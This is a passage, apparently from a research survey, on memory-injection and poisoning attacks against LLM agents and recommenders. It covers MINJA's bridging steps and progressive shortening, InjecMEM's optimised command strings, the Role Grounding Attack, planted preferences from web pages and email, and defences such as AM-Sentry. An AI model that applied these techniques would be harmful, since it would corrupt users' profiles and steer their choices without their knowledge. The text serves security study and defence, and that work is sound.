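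When Hao and colleagues froze the items' memories so that only users' memories could change, the attack kept about the same exposure on Movies and TV. Item memory is the channel from shopper to shopper, so with it frozen the fake accounts should influence no one, and any remaining exposure should come from the description alone. That is hard to reconcile with an ablation in which the attack on the same dataset depended heavily on the accounts' paths. Reading a sample of memories before and after the attack would probably explain the discrepancy, and the researchers already save snapshots of every agent's memory in the probe.

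Hu and colleagues did examine agents' memories, though with a much stronger attacker. They ran AgentCF on MovieLens film ratings with 100 users and took over a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents. They did this by replacing the agents' prompts or by planting an unusual idea, such as an obscure theatrical genre, in their memories. After every turn, a language model compared each remaining agent's memory with its original state and judged whether it had picked up the idea. In one standard run without defences, the idea reached 32% of the remaining user agents and 63% of the remaining item agents.

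Hu and colleagues compared two attacks that enter only through item descriptions. One planted an idea and the other altered the wording of the text, and the idea spread far better. AgentCF's memory update rewrites each profile as a fluent summary, and they found that this silently repaired the altered wording but preserved the planted meaning. This is independent evidence, from the memories themselves, for the first half of reflection laundering. It may also explain why rival attacks that swap characters or punctuation did so badly compared with VirusCascade. The idea planted in item descriptions spread from items to users and back, whereas an idea planted in users' profiles reached items but had trouble spreading from there to other users. This supports VirusCascade's choice to enter through product descriptions.

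No one has tested the second half, in which a plausible appeal becomes a genuine customer's stated taste, with an attacker as limited as VirusCascade's. The choice of model might also matter. Hu and colleagues found newer models harder to contaminate, with the two Claude 4.5 models holding up best, and suggest that broader knowledge helps these models correct more false content during reflection. But while a capable model can notice that an obscure genre is out of place in a film fan's profile, it has nothing to correct in a claim that a cushion is comfortable. Hao and colleagues varied the model that writes the attacker's text but always used GPT-4o-mini as the victim, so their results don't show whether a better model would be harder to manipulate.

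## False preferences in the user profile

Reflection requires a model to guess a shopper's taste from a purchase, but an assistant that fills the user profile from conversation can save a note such as "the user prefers paperbacks" directly from text it reads. That text may be the shopper's own message or a web page the shopper asked about. Whoever controls the page can try to make the assistant save a preference the shopper never expressed, and the attack doesn't require a purchase.

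Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the saving step as a formula that exposes the weak point:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W\big((q, d),\ \mathcal{M}\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}'$ are the memory store before and after a session, $q$ is what the user typed, and $d$ is any document or page that came with it. The writing step $W$ receives $q$ and $d$ together, whether the assistant does the writing itself or leaves it to a memory manager, a separate program that reads the conversation and decides what to keep. A note that begins "the user prefers" should depend only on $q$, but nothing in the rule enforces this. As with reflection laundering, the saved note then doesn't show where the claim came from.

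### How the words come to count as the user's

An advertiser can put words directly into $q$. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes websites with a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button links to the assistant's site, and the link contains a prompt that the assistant's site puts in the input box. The prompt asks for the summary, then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The assistant receives the whole prompt as a message from its user. Reading it more carefully wouldn't help the assistant much, because the user did send it, though probably without reading it.

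Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked through AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive ones tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get a brand into AI memory.

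These numbers count attempts. They are good evidence that ordinary companies want to corrupt profiles, but the post contains no evidence that they have succeeded. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a corrupted assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant.

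Pulipaka and colleagues put the attacker's words in $d$ instead. The attacker controls a web page, an email or a shared document, and adds a passage that induces the writing step to save a chosen claim as a fact about the user. In their example, a marketing page causes an assistant to record that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. The passage is a reusable wrapper that can hold any claim. To find a good wrapper, the researchers had one language model propose versions, tested each on a batch of documents, and had a second model explain the failures so that the first could revise. The wrapper has to present an outside claim as something the user wants remembered, a deception that a careful reader could detect.

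*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Role Grounding Attack, which plants a preference without saying anything false about the victim. It targets agents that exchange tips on social platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. Suppose Ines's agent reads such a platform, and a man named Marek wants more people to use BookLantern, a fictional tool for searching bookshops. The error then develops as follows.

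1. Marek tells his own agent that he prefers BookLantern for finding books.
2. Marek's agent publishes a post that recommends the tool and quotes this conversation. The post names its publisher and explains that the conversation was with the publisher's owner. Inside the quotation, Marek appears only under the label "user".
3. Ines's agent reads the post. Its memory system extracts the preference along with the label "user", and leaves out the sentence that explained whose user this was.
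4. In the memory of Ines's agent, "user" ordinarily means Ines. The stored note therefore gives BookLantern as her preference.
5. Later, Ines asks for a novel. The memory system retrieves the note, and her agent calls BookLantern because that seems to be what she likes.

Bu and colleagues describe this with a function $\omega$, where $\omega(a)$ is the person whom agent $a$ serves. Let $a$ be Ines's agent and $a^*$ be Marek's. The two readings of the quoted label are

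$$\text{correct:}\quad \text{user} \;\to\; \text{the publisher's user} \;\to\; \omega(a^*)$$

$$\text{default:}\quad \text{user} \;\to\; \omega(a)$$

The correct reading requires looking up who published the post and then whom that publisher serves. The default reading uses only one lookup and gives Ines as the answer.

Their experiments support this explanation. With 125 attack posts, 76% of the resulting entries in the agent memory system A-MEM credited the victim's user and omitted the publisher, as did 78% in Mem0 and 99% in Hindsight, two other such systems. To check whether the systems had identified the right person but worded the entries badly, the researchers had each system label every entry, as it saved it, as belonging to "my owner" or to "other". Mem0 labeled 92% of the entries "my owner", and the other two systems labeled all of them that way. The mistake therefore happens when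 the systems work out who is speaking.

Mem0 attributed only 18% of the entries correctly when the post quoted a conversation that gave the preference as the owner's. The figure rose to 92% when the post gave the preference as the publishing agent's own, and to 95% when it mentioned the owner's preference without quoting a conversation. The attack also worked without chat labels. Bu and colleagues tried posts that put the owner's preference in a task brief, a feedback report or a repost of the owner's notes, and these still steered DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the attacker's tool in 51% to 100% of requests, depending on the memory system.

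Emails can add false facts to an agent's memory as well as false preferences. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied office assistants that turn every incoming email and calendar invitation into a memory. Their attack, GhostWriter, therefore needs no special persuasion to get a false claim saved. In their example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A message thanking Ines for making one bookshop her regular supplier could enter her profile the same way, but Torres and colleagues tested office tasks, not product recommendations.

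### From a stored note to a different answer

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on six models. They paired 500 claims about a user's preferences, beliefs or habits with realistic documents and counted how often the assistant saved a note with the same meaning. They then mixed planted notes with harmless ones and started new conversations without the document. In half of these conversations, the user asked about something related to the planted claim, and the table gives the results for that half.

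| Model | Saved, when the assistant writes its own memory | Saved, when a separate manager writes it | Retrieved later | Affected the answer, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% |
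| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% |

The models that saved the most claims were not the ones that used the saved notes most. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every claim, but only about half of the notes it retrieved affected its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to make save anything, but it acted on 69% of the notes once it had them. This makes sense because a note in the profile looks like something the user said, whereas the original document looked like a stranger's text. The last column is based on about 100 conversations per model and has a margin of error of six to ten points either way.

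A planted claim had much less effect when the user's question was unrelated to it. In those cases, the memory manager retrieved the note 3% to 8% of the time, and even when the model had the note, it affected 0% to 6% of answers. For example, a false preference for a brand of drink does little until the user asks about drinks. This offers a recommender little protection, because nearly every request in a category is related to a preference about that category.

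Pulipaka and colleagues report that, over the whole chain, 41% to 74% of attacks changed the answer to a related question and at most 1% changed the answer to an unrelated one. The 41% to 74% range presumably describes assistants that write their own memory, because the whole chain can't succeed more often than the saving step, and Claude with a separate memory manager saved only 13.6% of the claims.

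A second set of tests used claims about how an agent should act, such as which tools or procedures to use, and measured whether the agent's behaviour changed in a simulated workspace. The planted notes affected 60% to 89% of related tasks, but the published versions of *Hidden in Memory* describe these figures differently. The abstract listed by the ICML machine-learning conference gives them as a share of successful injections, while the longer version's abstract gives them as a share of successful retrievals, which matches the researchers' definition of the measure. The rate among injections would be slightly lower, since the manager retrieved 94% to 98% of the notes for related tasks.

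The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted claim in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that working attacks carry over to the real products, but not how often attacks in general would succeed there. The test measured only whether the assistants saved the claim.

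A much simpler attack matters more for shops, where anyone can write a review. As a baseline, Pulipaka and colleagues put the claim in an invented user review at the end of a document. The two GPT models saved it in 3% to 4% of cases and Claude never did, but Gemini saved it in 62%, Kimi in 63% and DeepSeek in 79% when they wrote their own memory. When a separate manager wrote the memory, no model's rate exceeded 6%.

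A language model read each later conversation and judged whether the answers reflected the planted note. The study did not measure product recommendations, and the drinks example is only an illustration. The study found that commercial claims and operational sabotage were among the easiest to plant, and that invented personal attributes were harder.

An attacker can also word a claim so that the memory system is more likely to retrieve it. Both Pulipaka and colleagues and Torres and colleagues do this by rewriting the claim $m$ to raise its average similarity to the questions they expect the user to ask:

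$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q_i \in Q} \cos\big(e(m),\ e(q_i)\big)$$

$Q$ is the attacker's list of likely questions, $e$ turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts are close in meaning. The attacker only has to guess the subject, without seeing the victim's memory or questions. The attack could be particularly effective against AgentRAG, which searches a shopper's long-term memory using the candidates' descriptions. AgentRAG would tend to retrieve a false preference worded like the target's description exactly when the target is among the candidates. Neither study tested such a system.

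In GhostWriter's tests, too, agents saved planted content more often than they acted on it. Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios against five memory agents, each with four language models. Four of the agents store mainly facts, while ExpeL stores records of past action plans. The agents saved the planted content in about 98% of runs, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite incoming text before saving it, ever failed to. Activation, where the planted memory steered what the agent did, averaged about 60%.

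Bu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that crediting a preference to the wrong person changes the agent's behaviour. They sorted the retrieved notes by whom each one named as the owner of the preference. When a note gave the preference to the victim's user, the agent chose the attacker's tool 93% to 96% of the time. The recommendation was the same when a note correctly gave the preference to the publisher or the publisher's owner, but the agent then chose the tool only 8% to 9% of the time, about what random choice among ten tools would give.

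### A planted preference against plain advertising

The main test of the Role Grounding Attack used 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, academic papers and the weather. For each request, the agent chose one of ten similar tools. The attack made the agent choose the attacker's tool in 92.37% of cases on average, across five memory systems and six language models. In the shopping requests, a successful attack made the agent use the attacker's shopping service, but Bu and colleagues did not measure which products the service or the agent then recommended. A company that controls the service could decide which products it returns, so control over the tool may be worth more to a seller than one place in a ranking.

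The experiment's design probably made the attack easier. Each scenario was a single discussion thread of one post and eight comments, so the agents' memories contained little on the subject besides the planted note. The tools were also designed to be nearly interchangeable, and an agent with no good reason to prefer any of them will follow a weak hint. The attack may work less well when products differ in price and quality.

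The researchers compared their attack with advertising text written for language models. The strongest version, which they call Adversarial Search, exaggerates the merits of the attacker's tool and disparages its rivals. The agent sees this text when choosing a tool, so the text doesn't have to pass through memory. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and memory system, advertising succeeded 74% of the time and the planted preference 92%, but the results differed greatly between models.

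| Memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, advertising | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, planted preference | GPT-5.6-Terra, advertising | GPT-5.6-Terra, planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20.8% | 79.6% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| Mem0 | 9.6% | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| A-MEM | 22.8% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| LangMem | 25.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| MemOS | 63.6% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.2% |

Advertising did better than the planted preference in 11 of the 30 combinations. Nine of these used GPT-5.6-Terra or its sibling GPT-5.6-Luna, and the other two used Qwen3.8-Flash. On these models, an attacker who can edit a tool's description already gets nearly every request, and corrupting memory adds nothing. Bu and colleagues don't discuss why. The GPT-5.6 models may respond more literally to claims in a tool's description.

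Memory corruption has a clearer advantage when several attackers compete. In another test, different attacks promoted seven of the ten tools at once, and agents chose the tool favored by the planted preference for 78% of requests on average. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the planted preference beat advertising on all four memory systems, although advertising had done better on all four in the main test. GPT-5.6-Terra was again the exception, choosing the advertised tool more often than the planted one with A-MEM (58% against 42%) and LangMem (59% against 41%). Bu and colleagues argue that a user's own preference influences an agent more than exaggerated claims do, which seems right for most of their models but not for GPT-5.6-Terra.

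### Keeping the owner attached to the preference

If the attack works because the writing step saves a preference under the wrong person, a reminder of whose preference it is should help. Bu and colleagues put one before each memory update, filled in from the platform's records. It named the publisher, explained that quoted labels such as "user" refer to people in the publisher's own conversation, and asked the system to record each preference with its owner. In a single run of 110 requests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack's average success rate fell from 94% to 32%. The rate was 6% on A-MEM and 12% on LangMem, but 55% on Mem0 and 57% on MemOS, so the reminder doesn't reliably prevent the error.

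Pulipaka and colleagues tried the equivalent for documents. They wrapped outside content in tags that marked it as untrusted and told the assistant not to form memories from it. This keeps $d$ separate from $q$ in the formula above. With this defence, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of the preference and behaviour claims, down from 99.8%, and Kimi saved 4.8%, down from 95.0%. Gemini and Claude saved none, but GPT-5.4 still saved 70% and DeepSeek 79%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, GPT-5.4 saved 84%. An optimised instruction without tags worked better on GPT-5.4, but with that instruction Kimi saved 65% of the adapted attacks.

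Torres and colleagues propose a filter, AM-Sentry, that decides what an agent may save. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on its origin $o$, its trustworthiness $r$, its type $t$ and its usefulness $u$. Fixed arithmetic then decides:

$$U = 0.6\,u + 0.4\,r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o), \qquad \text{save only if } U > 0.4 \text{ and } V < 0.6$$

$U$ stands for value to the user and $V$ for vulnerability. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a plain fact. An instruction from an untrusted email, whose origin scores 0.2, gets $V = 0.8$, so the filter rejects it. A preference always passes the vulnerability test, because its $V$ is at most $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, even when the origin is unknown. A false fact always has $V = 0$. Only $U$ can keep a false preference out, and $U$ depends on how the judge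 rates the note. With low trust ($r = 0$) and moderate usefulness ($u = 0.5$), $U$ is 0.3 and the filter rejects the note. If the judge rates its trustworthiness as medium ($r = 0.5$), $U$ is 0.5 and the filter saves it.

Torres and colleagues designed these weights for an office assistant, where a planted instruction is the main danger. In a shop, the agent is meant to collect notes about what customers like, so a judge would probably rate such a note useful. AM-Sentry's strictest setting has a longer checklist, including whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, and a separate screen checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that the full defence greatly reduces the attack's success with little harm to the agent's work.

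### Likes the user never gave

Labelling the source of each note does not help when the false evidence is the agent's own behaviour. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated agents that browse a social feed and like posts on their owners' behalf. The platform in the simulation, OASIS, uses a conventional recommender, with no language model in the ranking. It turns the owner's biography and every post into embeddings, and scores a post $p$ for user $u$ as

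$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L} \text{sim}(p,q)\Big)$$

Here sim is cosine similarity and $L$ is the list of the five posts the account liked most recently. A post scores higher the more it resembles the biography and these recent likes. The like history is therefore a kind of user profile based on actions, although the person it describes liked none of the posts.

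The attacker knows the owner's biography and publishes 200 posts in a single round, divided into five groups of 40. The first group closely matches the biography, so its posts reach the feed without help. Each later group resembles the biography a little less but stays close to the group before it. When the agent likes posts from one group, the scores of the next group rise.

Suppose an ordinary post at the edge of the recommender's top 100 has a similarity of 0.80 to the biography, and a post from the attacker's last group has 0.68. With no likes on record, the attacker's post ranks lower. Now suppose the agent's last five likes are all from that group and are near-copies of one another. The attacker's post then scores $0.68 \times (1 + 1) = 1.36$. The ordinary post resembles those likes only as far as both resemble the biography, about $0.80 \times 0.68 = 0.54$, so it scores $0.80 \times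 1.54 = 1.23$ and falls below the attacker's post. Xing and colleagues derive the minimum similarity the last group needs for this to work, $\sigma_\star / (2 - \sigma_\star^2)$, where $\sigma_\star$ is the similarity of the marginal ordinary post. In this example, the minimum is 0.59.

The test of the attack used 50 user profiles and 2,000 ordinary posts, and ran for 400 rounds of browsing. In each round, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the top 100. Posts from the last group first filled half of the feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average, depending on the model behind the agent. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts became candidates only because of earlier likes, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of those. The chain worked even when the agent did not find the planted posts especially attractive. GPT-5.4-nano liked four of the five styles of planted post less often than ordinary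 posts (about 9% to 11%, against 12.3%).

Xing and colleagues measured the make-up of the feed and the number of likes, but not product recommendations. The planted posts in these runs kept the topics of ordinary posts, so the attacker gained space in the feed without yet using it to promote anything in particular.

In the main runs, the agent had no memory, and only the platform kept a list of likes. In another experiment, with GPT-5.4-nano, the agent saw its one, two, five or ten most recent likes under one of three prompts. The neutral prompt just included the list. The similarity-seeking prompt added that the agent tends to like posts resembling those on the list, and the novelty-seeking prompt added that it tends to avoid such posts.

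The instructions had more effect than the length of the list. Similarity-seeking agents let the planted posts take over the feed sooner, because the agent's own taste and the platform's score now favored the same posts. Novelty-seeking agents delayed the takeover, and far fewer planted posts became candidates or received likes. A recommender agent like AgentCF is closest to the similarity-seeking setting, since its task is to match candidates to a stored taste. Asking it to seek novelty would slow this attack, but the experiment did not measure how well the resulting feeds suited their owners, and a cookbook would be a poor recommendation for someone who wants another slow historical mystery.

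A platform could instead record whether the person or the agent gave each like, and count only the person's likes towards the score. OASIS's formula does not make this distinction. AgentCF would have the same problem if the agent also made the purchases, because the purchase record that reflection relies on would contain the agent's mistakes.

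## Poisoned records in experience memory

An agent that treats its own likes as evidence about its owner already relies somewhat on its past behaviour. An agent with experience memory relies on it much more, because it saves finished tasks and uses them as examples for new ones.

When a customer asks the shop agent for a present for a cyclist, the agent puts the records of its most similar past tasks, such as finding a present for a runner, in the prompt ahead of the new request. Each record shows what the agent searched for, which products it opened and what it bought. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe a prompt of this form:

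$$E_1,\ \dots,\ E_k,\ q$$

Here $q$ is the new request, and each example $E_i$ pairs a similar past request with the steps the agent took. The model continues the pattern in these examples. Since $k$ is small (three to five in their tests), a single crafted record can make up to a third of the examples the model sees.

Unlike a crafted description, a crafted record can also get a product onto the list of candidates to be ranked, because records of past tasks show the agent what to search for. For example, a record might show the agent answering a request for a cycling gift by searching for one brand of bell. If the agent copies that search, the brand's bells fill the candidate list and the ranking hardly matters.

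The attacks below did not target systems like AgentCF, which rank items from a user's profile. The closest test used an online shopping agent. Applying the other tests' results to recommenders is extrapolation.

### From write access to ordinary questions

AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, adapts the backdoor attack to an agent's memory. A backdoor attack on a neural network poisons the training data so that the network misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. AgentPoison instead poisons the stored examples. Each crafted record pairs a request containing a chosen phrase with the output the attacker wants. When a later request contains that phrase, the agent retrieves the crafted records and imitates them.

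The attacker must therefore write directly into the store and get the phrase into someone else's request. Dong and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote AgentPoison, object that an outsider can usually do neither. The "summarise" buttons that Microsoft found on company websites might supply the phrase, since they put an advertiser's words into the user's message, but the attacker would still lack write access.

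MINJA, the attack that Dong and colleagues propose, drops both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can send requests and read the replies but cannot see the store or alter anyone else's messages. The attack does assume that the agent keeps all its customers' records in one store.

### How MINJA gets the agent to write the record

The attacker picks a victim term and a target term. In a shop, the victim term is a product customers will ask for, and the target term is the product the attacker wants them to get. The attacker's ideal record has an ordinary request for the victim product, followed by steps that buy the target product. No agent would produce this record by itself, because the request doesn't mention the target.

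Dong and colleagues connect the two products with bridging steps, which are sentences in the agent's reasoning that give a false reason for switching from one product to the other. These steps come first in the stored answer, so a model that imitates the record starts with the false reason, and the switch then follows logically.

The attacker can't write these bridging steps into the store, which accepts only the agent's own answers. So the attacker adds an indication prompt to the request, a note that leads the agent to write the steps itself. This works, but the saved record contains an odd-looking request that the search would seldom match to what real customers type.

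Progressive shortening deals with the odd request. The attacker sends it again and again, each time with the last piece of the note cut off:

$$(a_v, r_1, \dots, r_n)\ \to\ (a_v, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1})\ \to\ \dots\ \to\ (a_v)$$

$a_v$ is the ordinary request mentioning the victim term $v$, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the pieces of the note. At each round, the agent retrieves its answer to the previous, nearly identical version and copies it. The final record is

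$$\big(a_v,\ [\,b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}\,]\big)$$

where $b_{v,t}$ stands for the bridging steps from $v$ to the target $t$, and $R_{a_t}$ for the steps that would have been right if the customer had asked for $t$. The note has gone from the request, but its effect on the answer remains.

Shortening may matter less than this account implies. Dong and colleagues left it out for three pairs of terms on a hospital-records agent. The share of attack requests that produced the answer the attacker wanted fell from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the attack's later success rate fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%, a difference of about five test questions out of 90.

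### What MINJA achieved

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, data and model, with nine pairs of terms in each. For each pair, they sent 15 attack requests shuffled among 50 ordinary ones, or ten among 30 for the quiz agent. They then sent new requests that mentioned the victim term. Injection success is the share of attack requests for which the agent wrote the steps the attacker wanted. Attack success is the share of new requests whose answers contained those steps.

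| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP, shopping in WebShop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping in WebShop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| EHRAgent, hospital records, one patient swapped for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, hospital records, one drug swapped for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Quiz agent, multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
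| Quiz agent, multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The agents handled requests that did not mention the victim term about as well as before, except for the quiz agent, whose accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Using a more capable model did not protect the agents. GPT-4o followed the planted shopping records more often than GPT-4 did, and DeepSeek-R1 followed planted quiz records more than 90% of the time. All of these models are much less capable than current ones, though.

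WebShop is a simulated store stocked with 1.18 million real Amazon products, and RAP is an agent that plans its shopping by consulting records of past trips. In the example Dong and colleagues give, a customer asks for a child's toothbrush. The planted record contains a false claim that toothbrushes are never in stock, and shows the agent searching for and buying a dental-floss product instead. This is the only test here in which one product displaces another, and it happens at the search step, before any ranking.

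For the 98.9% figure, Dong and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained the planted reasoning, whatever the agent finally bought. However, an agent whose reasoning leads it to search for floss is unlikely to buy a toothbrush. The GPT-4 average also covers a wide range, from 57% for some pairs of products to 97% for another.

RAP saves a record only when a task ends to the user's satisfaction. The attacker is the user during the attack, so they can express satisfaction with a bad result and have it saved. A real customer who asked for a toothbrush and got floss would notice. If they rejected the floss, RAP would not save another bad record, but the attacker's records would remain. A seller would more plausibly want to replace one toothbrush with another. Customers might accept the substitute, and the agent would then save the purchase as a new success.

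The test setup also favoured the attacker. Fifteen requests, each sent in up to six versions, could add up to 90 crafted records to a store with only 50 genuine ones. None of the genuine requests concerned the victim product, a toothbrush.

### Competition for the top places

A busy shop would have plenty of toothbrush records, and they would compete with the planted one for a place in the prompt. Suppose a seller of bicycle bells has planted one record in a shop agent's memory, and the agent retrieves the three most similar records for each request. A customer asks for a present for a cyclist. The similarity scores here are invented.

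| Stored request | Similarity to the new request | Place in the early store | Place in the later store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present for a cyclist, answered with the seller's bell (planted) | 0.82 | 1 | 5 |
| Present for a runner on a small budget | 0.74 | 2 | 7 |
| Lights for a commuter's bicycle | 0.69 | 3 | 8 |
| Present for a gardener | 0.61 | 4 | 9 |
| Five later requests for cycling presents | 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 | not yet stored | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

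In the early store, the planted record ranks first and the agent imitates it. A month later, five real customers have asked for cycling presents and four of their requests score above 0.82, so the planted record no longer reaches the prompt, even though the shop has added no defence.

The planted record gets in as long as fewer than $k$ genuine records score higher. If each of $n$ genuine records on the same subject has a chance $\pi$ of scoring higher, and the chances are independent, then

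$$P(\text{retrieved}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, \pi^{j} (1-\pi)^{n-j}$$

With $k = 3$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the planted record has a 69% chance of retrieval against four genuine rivals and a 5% chance against ten. A record worded more like a typical request might have $\pi = 0.2$, which gives it a 68% chance against ten rivals but only 4% against thirty. Planted records are therefore least likely to be retrieved in popular categories, where a seller has the most to gain, because those categories have more genuine records.

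The seller can respond by planting more records. Suppose three more copy customers' phrasing and so score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87. The top three would then be one genuine record (0.91) and two planted ones. If the store merged records with near-identical requests and answers, it would keep only the 0.90 record of the planted records, and the genuine record at 0.88 would take third place. Merging cuts the planted examples from two in three to one in three, which may still be enough to sway the recommendation.

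Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 while holding the attack constant. On WebShop the success rate barely changed (98.9% to 97.8%), as expected, since none of the added records mentioned the victim product. On the patient records it dropped from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest that questions about patients are short and look alike whoever the patient is, so the search has trouble picking out the planted ones. This is the same crowding effect as in the example, but in a real system, and it appeared in the one setting where ordinary records closely resembled the planted ones.

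Records planted by other attackers also compete with an attacker's own. When Dong and colleagues planted records for one pair of terms and then attacked with another, the second attack succeeded 70% of the time instead of 87% on the drug records, and 30% instead of 50% on the patient records. But asking a question takes almost no effort, so an attacker whose records have lost influence can ask more.

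### A single message that keeps coming back

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker only one interaction. The attacker tries to make the agent give a fixed output whenever anyone asks about a chosen topic, such as health. Their main test system, MemoryOS, logs each exchange, groups exchanges by subject, and searches them by both meaning and keywords.

The attacker's message has two parts, an anchor and a command. The anchor is a long passage that touches on many of the things people ask about the topic. It shares words with most later questions, and its embedding lies near the middle of the topic, so the search tends to find it whatever the question. The attacker can write it without knowing anything about the search system. The command is a short string, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen output.

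Gibberish of this kind is normally fragile. A program finds it by trying out changes on a copy of the model, and it tends to work only in the prompt it was tuned for. In an agent with memory, the attacker doesn't know which other records will be in the prompt or where the planted one will sit among them. Tian and colleagues therefore tune one string $c$ against many made-up prompts at once, keeping the changes that lower

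$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\Big[-\log P_\theta\big(y_\star \mid C_{i,p}(c)\big)\Big]$$

$C_{i,p}(c)$ is the $i$-th made-up prompt with the string inserted at position $p$, $y_\star$ is the output the attacker wants, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The average is low only if the string works in most prompts and most positions. Strings tuned on one prompt, and instructions written in plain English, had a success rate of zero in the same tests.

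Tian and colleagues filled the store with conversations on 19 topics, planted one message, and then asked roughly 50 questions on the target topic, repeating the process ten times. The agent retrieved the planted message for 61.4% of first questions, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. If these are running averages, the rate for questions 11 to 50 was about 34%, so the decline had nearly levelled off. The agent retrieved an ordinary paragraph about the topic for almost as many first questions (58.1%), but by the same calculation it did so for fewer than 5% of questions 11 to 50.

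Once the agent had retrieved the message, it gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time. The whole attack worked for 35.6% of questions, compared with 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system. Replacing synthetic conversations with real ones made little difference to the first-question results.

Tian and colleagues attribute the falling retrieval rate to a growing number of exchanges on the target topic. Those must have been mainly their own test questions, because all the background conversations that arrived after the attack were on other topics. The anchor does persist better than a plain paragraph, but it would have more trouble persisting in a shop with hundreds of genuine requests in the category.

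The chosen output was an insult followed by a refusal to answer. Making the agent name a product instead should be no harder, but it would name that product in reply to every request in the category, whether or not the product was suitable, so a seller would want a subtler attack.

The method also needs the model's parameters. A string tuned on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still worked on a fine-tuned copy of that model but failed completely on the versions with three and fourteen billion. Tuning on two versions together raised the success rates on those to 36.8% and 64.2%. Transfer between model families was worse. A string tuned on Qwen and Mistral together scored zero on Llama, although joining three separate strings end to end worked on all three. Shops that run a lightly adjusted open model are therefore much more exposed than those that run a closed commercial one.

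InjecMEM also depends on the store keeping the original text, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that rewrites its notes, as AgentCF does, would probably lose the command, since Hu and colleagues found that such rewriting repairs strange wording but preserves planted ideas. *Hijacking Agent Memory* argues more broadly that earlier attacks rely on the system storing whatever it receives and fail when it extracts and rewrites information. MINJA might survive rewriting better than InjecMEM because a bridging step is a plain claim that a summary can preserve, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

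### Several harmless records instead of one bad one

MINJA and InjecMEM each leave behind either an answer that doesn't fit its request or a string of nonsense. *MemIncept*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes this as a trade-off in which the more a record changes an agent's behaviour, the more malicious it tends to look. It tries to avoid this by dividing the attack among several ordinary-looking requests that have an effect only together.

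The attacker needs only to send queries and finds the set through an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the requests and keeps the better ones. A forward pass favours sets that lead the agent to the attacker's outcome when it reads the requests together. A backward pass favours requests close in meaning to what the victims will ask, so that the agent retrieves them when the victims ask it.

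In the bicycle shop, the bell seller might ask for a cycling present that doesn't come in sizes, then for one that fits through a letterbox, then for one that works on any bicycle. A bell is a fair answer each time. If an agent retrieves all three records for the next request, they look like a settled habit of recommending bells, yet none contains a false statement for a reviewer to flag. Merging duplicates wouldn't help much, because the requests are different.

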